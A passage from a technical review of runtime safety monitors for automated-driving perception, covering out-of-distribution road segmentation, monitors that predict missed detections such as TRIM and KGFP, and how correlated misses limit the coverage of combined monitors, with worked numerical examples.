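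PixOOD can therefore find a sofa, but it is not suited to catching a segmentation error on the cyclist. Her patches resemble the known class "person", so they are not anomalous, even if the segmentation network has labelled them as road.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, avoid this problem by identifying only the road. They use SAM 2, a general segmentation model that outlines whatever a user points to. Their software marks three fixed points low in the image as road and two points higher up as not road, and limits the search to the lower 70% of the image. Each pixel's anomaly score is 1 minus its probability of being road, so a cyclist and a sofa in the lane can both score highly.

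Road markings and manhole covers can also score highly, so a second general model estimates depth from the same image. The software discards a suspicious patch if its median depth is practically equal to that of the road immediately around it. It also discards patches smaller than 200 pixels. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm across shrinks to that size at about 42 m. A car can stop within that distance from 15 m/s, but not from 30 m/s, which takes 90 m at the same braking.

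The fixed points cause a more serious problem at close range. Varghese and colleagues acknowledge that a nearby obstacle can cover one of the points that are supposed to mark the road. The software would then give SAM 2 a point on the obstacle as an example of road.

### False alarms at 95% recall

Benchmarks for these methods usually report the false positive rate at 95% recall. The evaluators lower the alarm threshold until the method flags 95% of all obstacle pixels, then measure the share of normal pixels that it flags as well. Varghese and colleagues give these rates for three public test sets:

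| Method | LostAndFound | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 33.2% | 16.6% | 72.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 35.6% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| Several networks (ensemble) | 82.0% | 77.2% | 91.1% |
| SAM 2 with depth check | 3.2% | 3.8% | 69.7% |

The LostAndFound and RoadObstacle datasets contain obstacles on the road. According to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), RoadObstacle covers 31 types of obstacle under 12 combinations of road, light and weather. RoadAnomaly also includes objects elsewhere in the scene, which the SAM 2 method is not designed to find. Even the best method in the comparison flagged 50.4% of normal pixels on RoadAnomaly.

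The usual scoring hides much of this difficulty. De Martino and colleagues report a rate of 1.81% for PixOOD on LostAndFound when they count only the road region, and 70.49% when they count the whole image. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists similarly different rates for an older method, DenseHybrid: 0.71% on road obstacles and 52.65% on anomalies in general. A car can ignore alarms from trees and buildings only if it can locate the road. If it takes the road's location from the segmentation map under test, an error in the map can also hide an obstacle from the monitor.

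Better general-purpose vision networks help reduce false positives. *SAFe* (2026) finds that networks that learned from unlabelled images lowered the false positive rate by up to 33 percentage points compared with networks trained to classify labelled images. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 2.3% on another test set, Fishyscapes Static, after linking image features to text descriptions, and attributes its gains mainly to fewer false alarms in normal background.

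Still, a rate of 2% or 3% is high for a monitor that might trigger the brakes. If the road region has 500,000 pixels, 1.81% is about 9,000 pixels per image, or 45 times the area of the distant box. These pixels could produce few separate alarms if they cluster along the kerb, or many if they are scattered across the lane.

A monitor can also find 95% of obstacle pixels and still miss many obstacles, because one nearby obstacle can cover more pixels than dozens of distant ones. In *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation*, Rai, Karthik and colleagues (2025) therefore also score each object separately, using an F1 score out of 100. On video from LostAndFound, their own method based on SAM 2 had the lowest false positive rate, 6.2%, but an F1 score of only 14.7. An image-based method called EAM had the best F1 score, 46.7, but a false positive rate of 93.3%. EAM probably finds most obstacles well but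 gives a few of their pixels such low scores that it must flag almost everything to reach 95% recall. Engineers who choose a monitor by only one of these measures could get one that does badly on the other.

The threshold is also a problem, because evaluators set it using the correct labels, whereas a car must use one chosen in advance. Kang and colleagues measured a loss of accuracy in bad weather, which suggests that a threshold chosen on clear days may not work in snow.

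### Comparing the map with another source

Comparing a segmentation map with another source can reveal a confident miss, provided the other source does not make the same mistake. The simplest option is a second segmentation network, but networks that learned the same classes can both label a sofa as road. In the table, an ensemble, which measures disagreement between networks, did far worse on unknown obstacles than a single network's softmax probability.

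LiDAR is less likely to share that error. Intel's monitor projects doubtful LiDAR points onto the segmentation map to confirm them, and the same projection can also be used to check the map. If a dozen points between 0.3 and 1.5 m above the road land on pixels labelled "road", the map is probably missing an object. One such point is weak evidence, because a small error in alignment or timing can shift it across the edge of an object.

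This check should use the height of the points rather than a class from a LiDAR segmentation network, because that network can also fail on unknown objects. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) recorded real obstacles such as ladders, cardboard boxes and shopping carts by day and night and in rain and snow. They conclude that unseen objects remain a major challenge for current 3D segmentation.

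The car can also compare the map with the boxes from its object detector. Suppose the detector draws a box of 40 by 100 pixels around the cyclist. She and her bicycle might fill half of its 4,000 pixels. If the map labels only 50 of those pixels as person or bicycle, either the map has missed her or the box is a false detection. Conversely, a large person segment that no box covers suggests that the detector has missed someone.

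The rules need some tolerance. Several people can share one segment, so the monitor cannot just compare the number of segments with the number of boxes. The box of a half-hidden cyclist may include many pixels that belong to a van in front, so the required share of cyclist pixels must be low, perhaps 10%. But a threshold this low lets the map miss most of a fully visible person without an alarm. Segmentation and detection can also still fail from a common cause if they share a camera or network.

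### From a segment to the brakes

The planner needs to know where an obstacle is, and a segment gives only its position in the image. On a flat road, the software can estimate the distance from the segment's lowest pixel:

distance = camera height × focal length / pixels below the horizon

With a camera 1.5 m above the road and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a segment that ends 150 pixels below the horizon is 20 m away. The estimate fails if something hides the bottom of the object. If the lowest half metre of the cyclist is hidden, her segment ends 100 pixels below the horizon, and the formula gives 30 m instead of 20 m. A LiDAR distance is safer where one is available.

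The right response also depends on the kind of alarm. When an unknown-object monitor finds something in the safety-relevant zone, the car can treat it as an obstacle and brake. A low MetaSeg score instead means that a person in the segmentation map may not exist. It is safer to keep that person in the car's plan until LiDAR shows that the space is empty than to delete the segment immediately, because MetaSeg rejected about one in nine real segments in the original test, and one of those could be a pedestrian.

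*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies a similar principle to object detection. Low confidence in an object's class triggers further checks but does not directly change the car's plan. This prevents a single doubtful detection from causing hard braking, but the extra checks take time.

Waiting for several frames also reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) tests a monitor that detects risky situations on 30 minutes of normal driving in the CARLA simulator. Filtering over time reduced the share of frames with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. That monitor judges whole scenes. Individual obstacles are harder to follow because the software must match each segment with the right one in the previous frame. Varghese and colleagues confirm an obstacle only after it appears in consecutive frames, but on one set of real videos their tracker made slightly more errors than there were obstacles to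 track.

A faster monitor shortens the wait. At 25 images per second, three frames take 0.12 seconds, and a car at 15 m/s travels 1.8 m in that time. De Martino and colleagues sped up PixOOD from about 4 to 75 images per second on an embedded computer, so computing time need not be the obstacle. However, they reached that speed on images 640 pixels wide, but measured the 1.81% false positive rate on images 2,048 pixels wide. The distant box that covered 200 pixels would cover about 20 at the smaller size.

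## Monitors that predict a detector's misses

A monitor that checks a detector's confidence values cannot find a cyclist the detector missed, because without a box there is no confidence value to check. MetaSeg likewise cannot rate a person who has no segment. Some monitors therefore examine the detector's inner layers for signs that an object is missing from the detector's output. They need no second sensor and do not have to find the object themselves.

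### How a detector loses an object

Faster R-CNN, a widely used camera detector, first proposes about 1,000 regions of the image that might contain an object. It then adjusts the edges of each region and scores it for every known class and for background. It drops regions that score too low for every class. If several remaining boxes of one class overlap strongly, it keeps only the one with the highest score.

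Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022), in *What's in the Black Box?*, identify five ways in which such a detector can lose an object, here the cyclist:

- It proposes no region around her.
- It proposes a region, but the adjustment moves the box off her.
- It assigns her to the wrong class.
- It classifies every box around her as background.
- It finds her correctly but then deletes her box, because a badly placed box that overlaps it has a higher score.

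In the first case, the detector never gives her a score. In the third and fifth, the list contains a confident box with the wrong class or in the wrong place. In the fourth, her score is low, so the detector might find her with a lower threshold.

Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2019), in *Did You Miss the Sign?*, examined that remedy with a traffic sign detector. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 25% of the signs in normal Belgian test images, 50% in simulated rain and 60% in simulated fog. To miss only 25% in rain or fog, it would have had to accept every box it proposed, however low the score.

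### Traces in the inner layers

A detector's network processes an image or a LiDAR scan in layers. Each layer produces a stack of maps called channels. Each channel corresponds to one learned pattern, and its values, called activations, are high where that pattern appears.

Rahman and colleagues noticed that a missed sign usually still causes high activations at its location. Their monitor marks regions with high activations where the detector has reported nothing. It takes the highest value of each of 4,640 channels within a region, and a small classifier uses these values to predict whether the region contains a missed sign. When the monitor was set to find 80% of the missed signs, 90% of its alarms were correct in normal weather and 76.5% in simulated fog. However, the 80% excludes missed signs that produced no marked region.

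Later monitors for LiDAR detectors usually judge the whole frame. Their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is therefore the probability that a random bad frame, in which the detector missed something, gets a higher alarm score than a random good one. For example, if two bad frames score 0.8 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad frame scores higher in five of the six pairs of a bad and a good frame, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scores give 0.5, and a perfect monitor gives 1.

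Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024), in *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, trained a network to predict misses from the activations of CenterPoint, a LiDAR detector. On nuScenes, the network reached an AUROC of 0.933 using activations from a middle layer and 0.892 using those from the last layer. The researchers had expected the middle layer to work better because LiDAR points are sparse and earlier layers have a finer resolution.

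These high figures depend on what counts as a miss. A second paper by Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), reports that CenterPoint missed at least one object somewhere around the car in 98% of nuScenes frames. Even a perfect monitor would therefore raise an alarm on almost every frame. To avoid this, they counted only misses inside an ellipse reaching from 20 m behind the car to 30 m ahead and 10 m to each side. This reduced the share of frames with a miss from 98% to 75% on nuScenes and from 63% to 33% on KITTI. The best AUROC on nuScenes under this narrower definition was 0.81.

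To get that result, the researchers also removed all laser points outside the ellipse before the monitor processed the scan. The car then has to run a second copy of the detector's early stages on the reduced scan. On KITTI, removing the points lowered the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.74.

### TRIM, step by step

TRIM, a more recent monitor from the same research group, uses a narrower area and several frames instead of one. As Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, describe it, the monitor leaves CenterPoint unchanged and reads the activations of selected layers. For each channel, it calculates five statistics over the whole map: the mean, the standard deviation, the maximum, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The best version uses an early layer with 128 channels and a middle layer with 256, which gives

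5 × (128 + 256) = 1,920 numbers per frame

The software scales the numbers so that neither layer dominates. A small temporal convolutional network, which applies learned filters along a sequence, then processes the numbers from four successive frames covering 1.5 seconds. It uses only the current and earlier frames, so it could run in a moving car. The network outputs the probability that CenterPoint has missed an object in the current frame, and TRIM raises an alarm if this probability exceeds a threshold.

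For training and testing, the researchers considered a corridor 50 m long that extends 5.5 m to either side of the car's centre line. A frame is bad if at least one road user in the corridor has no listed object of a matching class within 3 m. A frame would therefore be bad if CenterPoint missed the half-hidden cyclist 43 m ahead.

This definition is lenient in some ways. A box with a confidence of only 0.15 counts as a detection, although a planner might ignore it, and a pedestrian listed 2.5 m from her true position also counts as detected. But a missed parked car 45 m ahead in the next lane counts against a frame as much as a missed cyclist 13 m ahead. Many of the bad frames are probably harmless, since Kaul and colleagues found that most perception errors require little braking or steering.

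The statistics make TRIM fast. Its temporal network takes about 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to extract and summarise the activations. But the statistics discard location, and a small object may barely change them. Suppose a channel's map has 10,000 cells and a cyclist covers four of them. If the activation in those four cells rises from 0 to 5, the mean rises by only 0.002. The 95th percentile may not change, and the maximum may come from a nearby lorry. TRIM therefore probably learns more about which scenes are difficult for CenterPoint than about the traces of a particular missed object.

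Reducing maps to summary statistics can lose useful information. In the group's 2024 comparison of layers, a monitor that used only means, maxima and standard deviations reached an AUROC of 0.73 on nuScenes, compared with 0.89 for one that used the complete maps of the last layer. The researchers chose statistics for TRIM because sequences of complete maps would take a lot of computation to process. They did not test whether complete maps from a single frame would outperform TRIM on the same task.

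### The nuScenes test

The test used 150 scenes that were not in TRIM's training data. They contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 (15%) were bad. The last column gives the share of good frames with a false alarm at 95% recall.

| Method | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance from the 50 most similar good frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
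| TRIM with one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM with four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence method treats a frame as suspicious if its highest box score is low. It did worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to get a high score.

This is a weak confidence monitor because it uses a single number per frame. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a monitor on the confidence scores of two camera detectors that reached AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on KITTI and BDD100K, another driving dataset. Their own monitor, which learns how much weight to give each of four inner layers, reached 0.72 to 0.91. Confidence scores cannot reveal the missing cyclist, but the scores of the other objects can show that a frame is difficult. TRIM's advantage might therefore be smaller against a trained confidence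 monitor. A count of the listed objects would also have been a useful comparison, given the suggested link between crowded frames and misses.

The gain from using several frames is small. It is larger than the variation between three training runs with different random starting values, but smaller than the difference between the same version's scores on the validation scenes (0.736) and the test scenes. Both versions of TRIM ran on the same test scenes, which makes the comparison fairer. Still, a version with a third layer had a false alarm rate of about 83% at 95% recall with either one or four frames, and 77% with eight.

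Adding that third layer, which comes from a later stage of the detector, lowered the AUROC from 0.704 to 0.692. This agrees with the group's earlier finding about LiDAR detectors. Different layers are useful for cameras. Keser and Knoll's monitor gave almost no weight to the earliest layer and relied on middle layers for KITTI and deeper ones for BDD100K. The TRIM researchers compared all the layer combinations on the test scenes, so the AUROC for the best one is probably slightly too high.

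TRIM can also predict whether a future frame will be bad. The three-layer version had an AUROC of 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead, about the same as for the current frame. In the cyclist example, 1.5 seconds of warning corresponds to 15 m of distance. But a detector that misses an object now will often still miss it half a second later, so in some of these cases TRIM may only be detecting a miss that has already begun.

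### From rates to alarms

AUROC does not depend on how common bad frames are, so it gives little idea of how many alarms would be wrong. The test had 5,101 good frames and 918 bad ones. At 95% recall, TRIM catches

0.95 × 918 ≈ 872 bad frames

and raises false alarms on

0.759 × 5,101 ≈ 3,870 good frames

Fewer than one alarm in five is correct. The same calculation for other thresholds gives:

| Share of bad frames caught | Bad frames caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Share of silent frames that are bad |
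|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 27% | 11% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,561 | 22% | 7% |
| 90% | 826 | 3,275 | 20% | 5% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,872 | 18% | 4% |

At 95% recall, an alarm from TRIM raises the probability of a miss only from 15%, the share of all frames that are bad, to 18%. Having no alarm is more informative, as it lowers the probability to about 4%, but this happens on only a fifth of the frames. At 99% recall, every version raised false alarms on more than 90% of good frames.

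As in the segmentation benchmarks, the researchers used the test labels to set these thresholds. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 instead, TRIM caught 66% of the bad frames on average and raised false alarms on 37% of the good ones. This recall varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Engineers who retrain the monitor would therefore have to set its threshold again.

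With Faster R-CNN on BDD100K, Keser and Knoll report that their monitor missed only 3.1% of the bad frames. Its AUROC of 0.716 suggests that this low miss rate came with many false alarms, but they do not report the false-alarm rate. They found that some apparent false alarms came from incomplete labels, for example where nobody had labelled distant vehicles. Similar gaps in nuScenes would make TRIM's results look somewhat worse than they are.

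### Comparing the detector with a foundation model

Another approach compares the detector's activations with those of a second network. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor, KGFP, that predicts whether a YOLOv8 detector has missed a person. The second network is DINO, a foundation model (a large general-purpose network) trained on images without labels.

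KGFP takes activations from YOLOv8 at three resolutions, suited to small, medium and large objects, and merges them. DINO summarises the whole image in 768 numbers. Attention layers, which learn which parts of one input matter for another, combine the merged activations with this summary. Two small networks then reduce the result and the DINO summary to 64 numbers each. If a and b are these two lists, KGFP calculates the cosine of the angle between them:

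similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The similarity is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Training adjusts the networks so that the lists align when YOLOv8 finds everyone in the image and diverge when it misses someone. KGFP accepts an image if the similarity is above 0.843, an angle of less than about 33 degrees. Two random lists of 64 numbers would almost never be that similar, so the researchers expect meaningless activations to cause an alarm.

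KGFP was trained and tuned on 64,115 images of people from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested on 2,693 others. YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in all the test images and 84.5% of those in the images that KGFP accepted. KGFP's threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of the images in which YOLOv8 had found everyone. Its AUROC was 0.929.

Three methods that only look for unfamiliar activations barely helped. Among the images they accepted, YOLOv8 found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people. This is good evidence that recognizing unfamiliar images is a different problem from predicting missed people, and the Connected Dependability Cage's Anomaly Monitor has the same weakness. But unlike KGFP, these methods had no examples of failures to learn from. A monitor trained on the same examples as KGFP, but using only DINO's output, reached 69.1%. One that used both networks but replaced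 the angle with an ordinary classifier reached 83.7%, so the angle contributes less than one percentage point. The paper gives no result for a monitor trained on YOLOv8's activations alone, so it is unclear how much DINO adds.

KGFP raises the percentage of people detected by rejecting images in which YOLOv8 probably missed someone. It does not find the missed people, and YOLOv8 still missed 15.5% of the people in the accepted images. The test images contained four people on average, and YOLOv8 has more chances to miss someone in a crowded image, so rejecting crowded images would also raise the percentage. The paper does not report how many images KGFP rejected or compare KGFP with a simple count of people.

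The test also differs greatly from driving. COCO consists of single photographs, and a missed person in the background counts as much as one directly in front of the camera. The test closest to driving used images with rain, snow or fog. On these, KGFP raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%, a much smaller gain than in ordinary photographs. Across six unusual kinds of image, including bad weather, cartoons and sketches, the average rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. The paper's conclusion claims 85% for new kinds of image, which contradicts these results. Among the cartoons that KGFP accepted, YOLOv8 found fewer than one person in five, so KGFP does not reliably raise an alarm on unfamiliar input.

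KGFP's training data may also have been too easy. Its examples of failure came from the same COCO images that YOLOv8 was trained on, and detectors usually make fewer mistakes on images they have trained on. Keser and Knoll avoid this problem by training their monitor on images that the detector has not seen.

KGFP must also run DINO on every image it checks, and Zimmermann and colleagues have not measured the delay this adds. They suggest checking only some frames. If a car at 15 m/s runs the check twice a second, it travels 7.5 m between checks.

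### Uses for an unreliable alarm

The safest use for such a monitor is to select recordings for engineers to label. The 1,678 frames that TRIM flags at 50% recall include 459 bad ones, whereas a random selection of the same size would contain about 256. A false alarm then wastes some labelling time but cannot cause a collision. Engineers would still need to label some randomly chosen frames to find the misses that TRIM does not flag.

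The car could also slow down, which does not require knowing where the missed object is. Suppose it slows from 15 to 10 m/s whenever TRIM raises an alarm. At 95% recall, the alarm would be active in 79% of the test frames, so the car would average about 11 m/s. A car without a monitor could drive at a constant 11 m/s, arrive just as soon and always be able to stop within about 16 m. At 50% recall, the average speed would be 13.6 m/s, but the car would be at full speed in half of the bad frames. Reducing speed gradually as the score rises might work better than using a fixed threshold, but nobody has tested this with TRIM.

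The alarm could also trigger a check that is too slow to run on every frame, such as a second detector. At 80% recall, this check would run on 55% of the frames and skip a fifth of the bad ones. At 95% recall, it would run on 79% of the frames, which saves little computing time. A geometric LiDAR check can run on every frame and locate the missed object, so there is little reason to make it wait for TRIM's alarm.

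None of this would justify emergency braking on the monitor's alarm alone. TRIM's alarm means only that CenterPoint may have missed something in a 550 m² corridor, so the planner has no specific object to steer around. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend using the monitor as a lightweight additional signal and combining it with other evidence. That evidence should come from a different sensor where possible, because if the van completely hides the cyclist from the LiDAR, none of CenterPoint's layers contains any information about her.

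## How much several monitors cover together

An alarm as unreliable as TRIM's is useful mainly alongside other monitors, and most of the architectures described so far combine several checks. Their safety depends on coverage, the share of dangerous perception errors that at least one monitor flags in time to act. The monitors' individual miss rates don't determine coverage on their own, because it also depends on how often the monitors miss the same error.

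### Misses that overlap

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of the dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, extend this calculation to failures that are not independent. They use the correlation ρ, which is 0 if a miss by one monitor makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if both always miss the same errors. If each monitor misses a share p of the errors, then

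share missed by both = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

If two monitors each miss 10% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the share of errors that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%. The second monitor catches 90% of all errors but only 45% of those that the first one misses.

The correlation matters even more when the monitors are good. If each monitor misses one error in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same error about one time in a million. A correlation of 0.01 between their misses raises this to about 11 in a million.

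### Three ways to combine alarms

Suppose each monitor also raises a false alarm in 5% of the frames where perception is working correctly. The car can respond when either monitor raises an alarm, or only when both do.

| Rule | Missed errors, independent | Missed errors, correlation 0.5 | False alarms, independent | False alarms, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 10% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
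| Either alarms | 1% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| Both must alarm | 19% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Responding to either alarm catches the most errors but also produces the most false alarms. In the worst case, the monitors never raise a false alarm in the same frame, and their false alarm rates add up to 10%. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) uses this rule, despite the extra false alarms, for a robot with one fast monitor and one slow monitor based on a vision-language model. The rule makes it easy to see what each monitor contributes and lets the two run at different speeds.

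Requiring both monitors to raise an alarm removes most false alarms, but the pair then misses more errors than either monitor alone. This rule could suit a response that is itself dangerous, such as emergency braking on a highway.

A monitor that needs little computation can also trigger one that needs more. The car again responds only if both raise an alarm. The second monitor never examines an error that the first has missed, so the first has to be very sensitive. Suppose the first misses 2% of errors and raises false alarms in 40% of good frames, while the second still misses 10% of errors and raises false alarms in 5% of good frames. If the two are independent, the pair misses 11.8% of errors and raises false alarms in 2% of good frames, and the second monitor runs on only about 40% of good frames.

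*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar arrangement for a drone that must land in an emergency. The drone segments a low-resolution image to find possible landing areas, then segments only those areas again at full resolution. In a car, a second detector could examine only the part of the image that contains the planned path.

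### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin and colleagues propose three measures for comparing monitors of any kind:

safety gain = hazard without the monitor − hazard with it

residual hazard = hazard with the monitor − hazard with perfect perception

availability cost = performance without the monitor − performance with it

The simplest version counts every frame equally. Suppose the detector makes a dangerous error in 100 of 1,000 frames. A monitor with the rates above catches 90 of these errors, misses 10 and raises a false alarm in 45 of the 900 good frames. Its safety gain is 0.090, its residual hazard 0.010 and its availability cost 0.045. If the second monitor is added with a correlation of 0.5, and the system responds to either alarm, the residual hazard falls to 0.0055 and the availability cost rises to 0.066.

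Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored detector, here 0.1. This sum is a useful check on published results because it should be the same for every monitor tested on the same detector and data.

Hazard can also mean accidents, which may lead to a very different conclusion. Guerin and colleagues simulated a pedestrian stepping out from between parked cars, in 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun glare. Their monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or if a detected box appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

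| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

On single frames, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with few false alarms. In the simulated drives, it prevented only half of the accidents, and its stops eliminated 80% of the driving time. A single false alarm ended a run, so the car stopped in most runs even though the false alarm rate per frame was low. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so a real car would probably have avoided fewer accidents.

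### A fuzzy monitor for a stopped car ahead

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) apply the same measures to a camera detector that must find a stopped car ahead. In their scenario, the tracker loses the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. They count any missed object as a misperception, but only misses in a region directly ahead as hazardous. Because their test used individual images from BDD100K, a single miss in that region counted as hazardous.

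The monitor uses weather, type of street, time of day, and measures of brightness, contrast and blur to assess the conditions in which the detector is working. During training, it groups similar conditions and gives each group a rule that people can read, such as "if the conditions resemble this example, expect a misperception". The rules are fuzzy, meaning an image can belong partly to a group. The monitor formed ten groups and linked two to unreliable detection, one of which was a dark city street on a clear night.

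Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from the conditions in which the car may drive, then tested the monitor on the remaining images. They compared it with three other learned monitors and with one that raised alarms at random. These are the results for hazardous misperceptions:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of hazards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 | 40% |
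| Naive Bayes | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 | 38% |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 | 23% |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 | 85% |
| Fuzzy | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 | 0% |

A monitor that rejects 40% of images at random will catch about 40% of the hazards. By that standard, none of the learned monitors was clearly useful. The neural network caught 85% of the hazards, but it rejected 77% of all images. Salvi and colleagues concede that, for misperceptions in general, naive Bayes and the decision tree were no better than the random monitor.

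The fuzzy monitor rarely interfered with driving, but it caught none of the hazardous misperceptions. This contradicts the abstract's claim that it increased safety more than other monitors did. The researchers attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions. That may be part of the reason, but some hazards remained for the monitor to catch.

The figures are also too uncertain to rank the monitors. The sum of safety gain and residual hazard ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057 across the monitors, so the researchers probably did not score them all on the same images. The rates correspond to only about a dozen hazardous images. Even so, the results suggest that lighting and weather alone reveal little about whether the detector has missed a particular car.

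The researchers also estimated a crash rate of 0.00051 per frame, or about one crash every three minutes at ten frames per second. They assumed a stopped car every 500 m and a crash after every miss. The second assumption makes the estimate pessimistic because some misses are harmless, which is why it matters to separate them from hazardous ones.

### Three levels of monitoring on a runway approach

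In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) assign a different risk to each of three monitors:

- The **operating-domain monitor** checks whether the system is working in conditions for which its engineers designed it. It can use other sensors, such as GPS.
- The **out-of-distribution monitor** looks for inputs that differ from the training data although the conditions are permitted. It examines only the input.
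- The **out-of-model-scope monitor** looks for signs that this particular network has made a mistake, even on a familiar input. It examines the network's internal values or output.

The researchers tested this framework on a camera system that detects the runway as an aircraft lands. The operating-domain monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and orientation were within the permitted approach. The out-of-distribution monitor compared each image's brightness, colour saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor recorded the ranges of the network's last-layer values during correct detections and raised an alarm when new values fell outside them.

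The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of runways that were not in the training data. The detector missed the runway or reported a false one in 20.2% of the images. The last two columns were calculated from the published figures.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong results caught | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% |
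| Out of distribution | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% |
| Out of model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% |

The three monitors together halved the hazard. The measured residual hazard was 0.105, very close to the 0.100 expected if their misses were independent. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other.

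However, monitors that reject images at random also have independent misses. The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors rejected correct results almost as often as wrong ones. Adding them to the out-of-model-scope monitor meant rejecting another third of the images it had accepted. About 19% of those extra rejections were wrong results, compared with 18% of all the images it had accepted. On this test set, random rejection would have worked about as well. (An operating-domain monitor is supposed to reject images taken outside the permitted approach, even if the detector handles them correctly, so part of its availability cost is intentional.)

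The out-of-distribution monitor was more useful on images the researchers had deliberately degraded. With strong noise, the detector was wrong in 81.6% of the images, and the monitor rejected all of them. But with a medium level of "frosted blur", it caught only 16% of the wrong results.

The division into levels carries over to driving, and so does the finding that monitors with different inputs can have nearly independent misses, but the rates do not. Every test image contained exactly one runway, so an empty detector output was always an error, whereas a detector that finds nothing in a traffic lane is usually correct. Six numbers were also enough to describe the permitted approach, but no list that short could describe a city street.

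### How often systems miss the same thing

Studies of driving monitors rarely report how often two of them miss the same error. *ReAP* (2026) reports this for robots that handle objects. One of its monitors detects failures that are already visible, and the other predicts failures from the robot's planned action. A robot controlled by the OpenVLA model failed in 75 of 150 runs. The predictor missed 17 of these failures, the detector missed 30, and both missed the same 13. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 7.

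The predictor alone caught 58 failures with 13 false alarms. Responding to an alarm from either the predictor or the detector caught 62 failures with 21 false alarms, so the detector added four caught failures and eight false alarms. Requiring an alarm from both caught 41 failures with 6 false alarms.

The closest evidence from driving concerns detectors. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their results and those from *ReAP* give the following correlations:

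| Systems | Missed by one | Missed by the other | Missed by both | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot monitors, OpenVLA | 22.7% | 40.0% | 17.3% | 9.1% | 0.40 |
| Robot monitors, π0 model | 30.0% | 21.7% | 15.0% | 6.5% | 0.45 |
| Camera and LiDAR, all distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Camera and LiDAR, 0 to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
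| Camera and LiDAR, 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| Camera and LiDAR, 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Camera and LiDAR, over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

The systems differ too much for a correlation of about 0.4 to be a general rule, but none of these pairs was close to independent.

For a car that needs 27 m to stop, the row for 10 to 30 m matters most. At that distance, the LiDAR detector found 69% of all objects but only 54% of those the camera detector missed, so its coverage as a monitor for the camera would be 54%. Its coverage of dangerous misses could be higher or lower, because the count includes hidden and harmless objects in every direction.

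### Common causes

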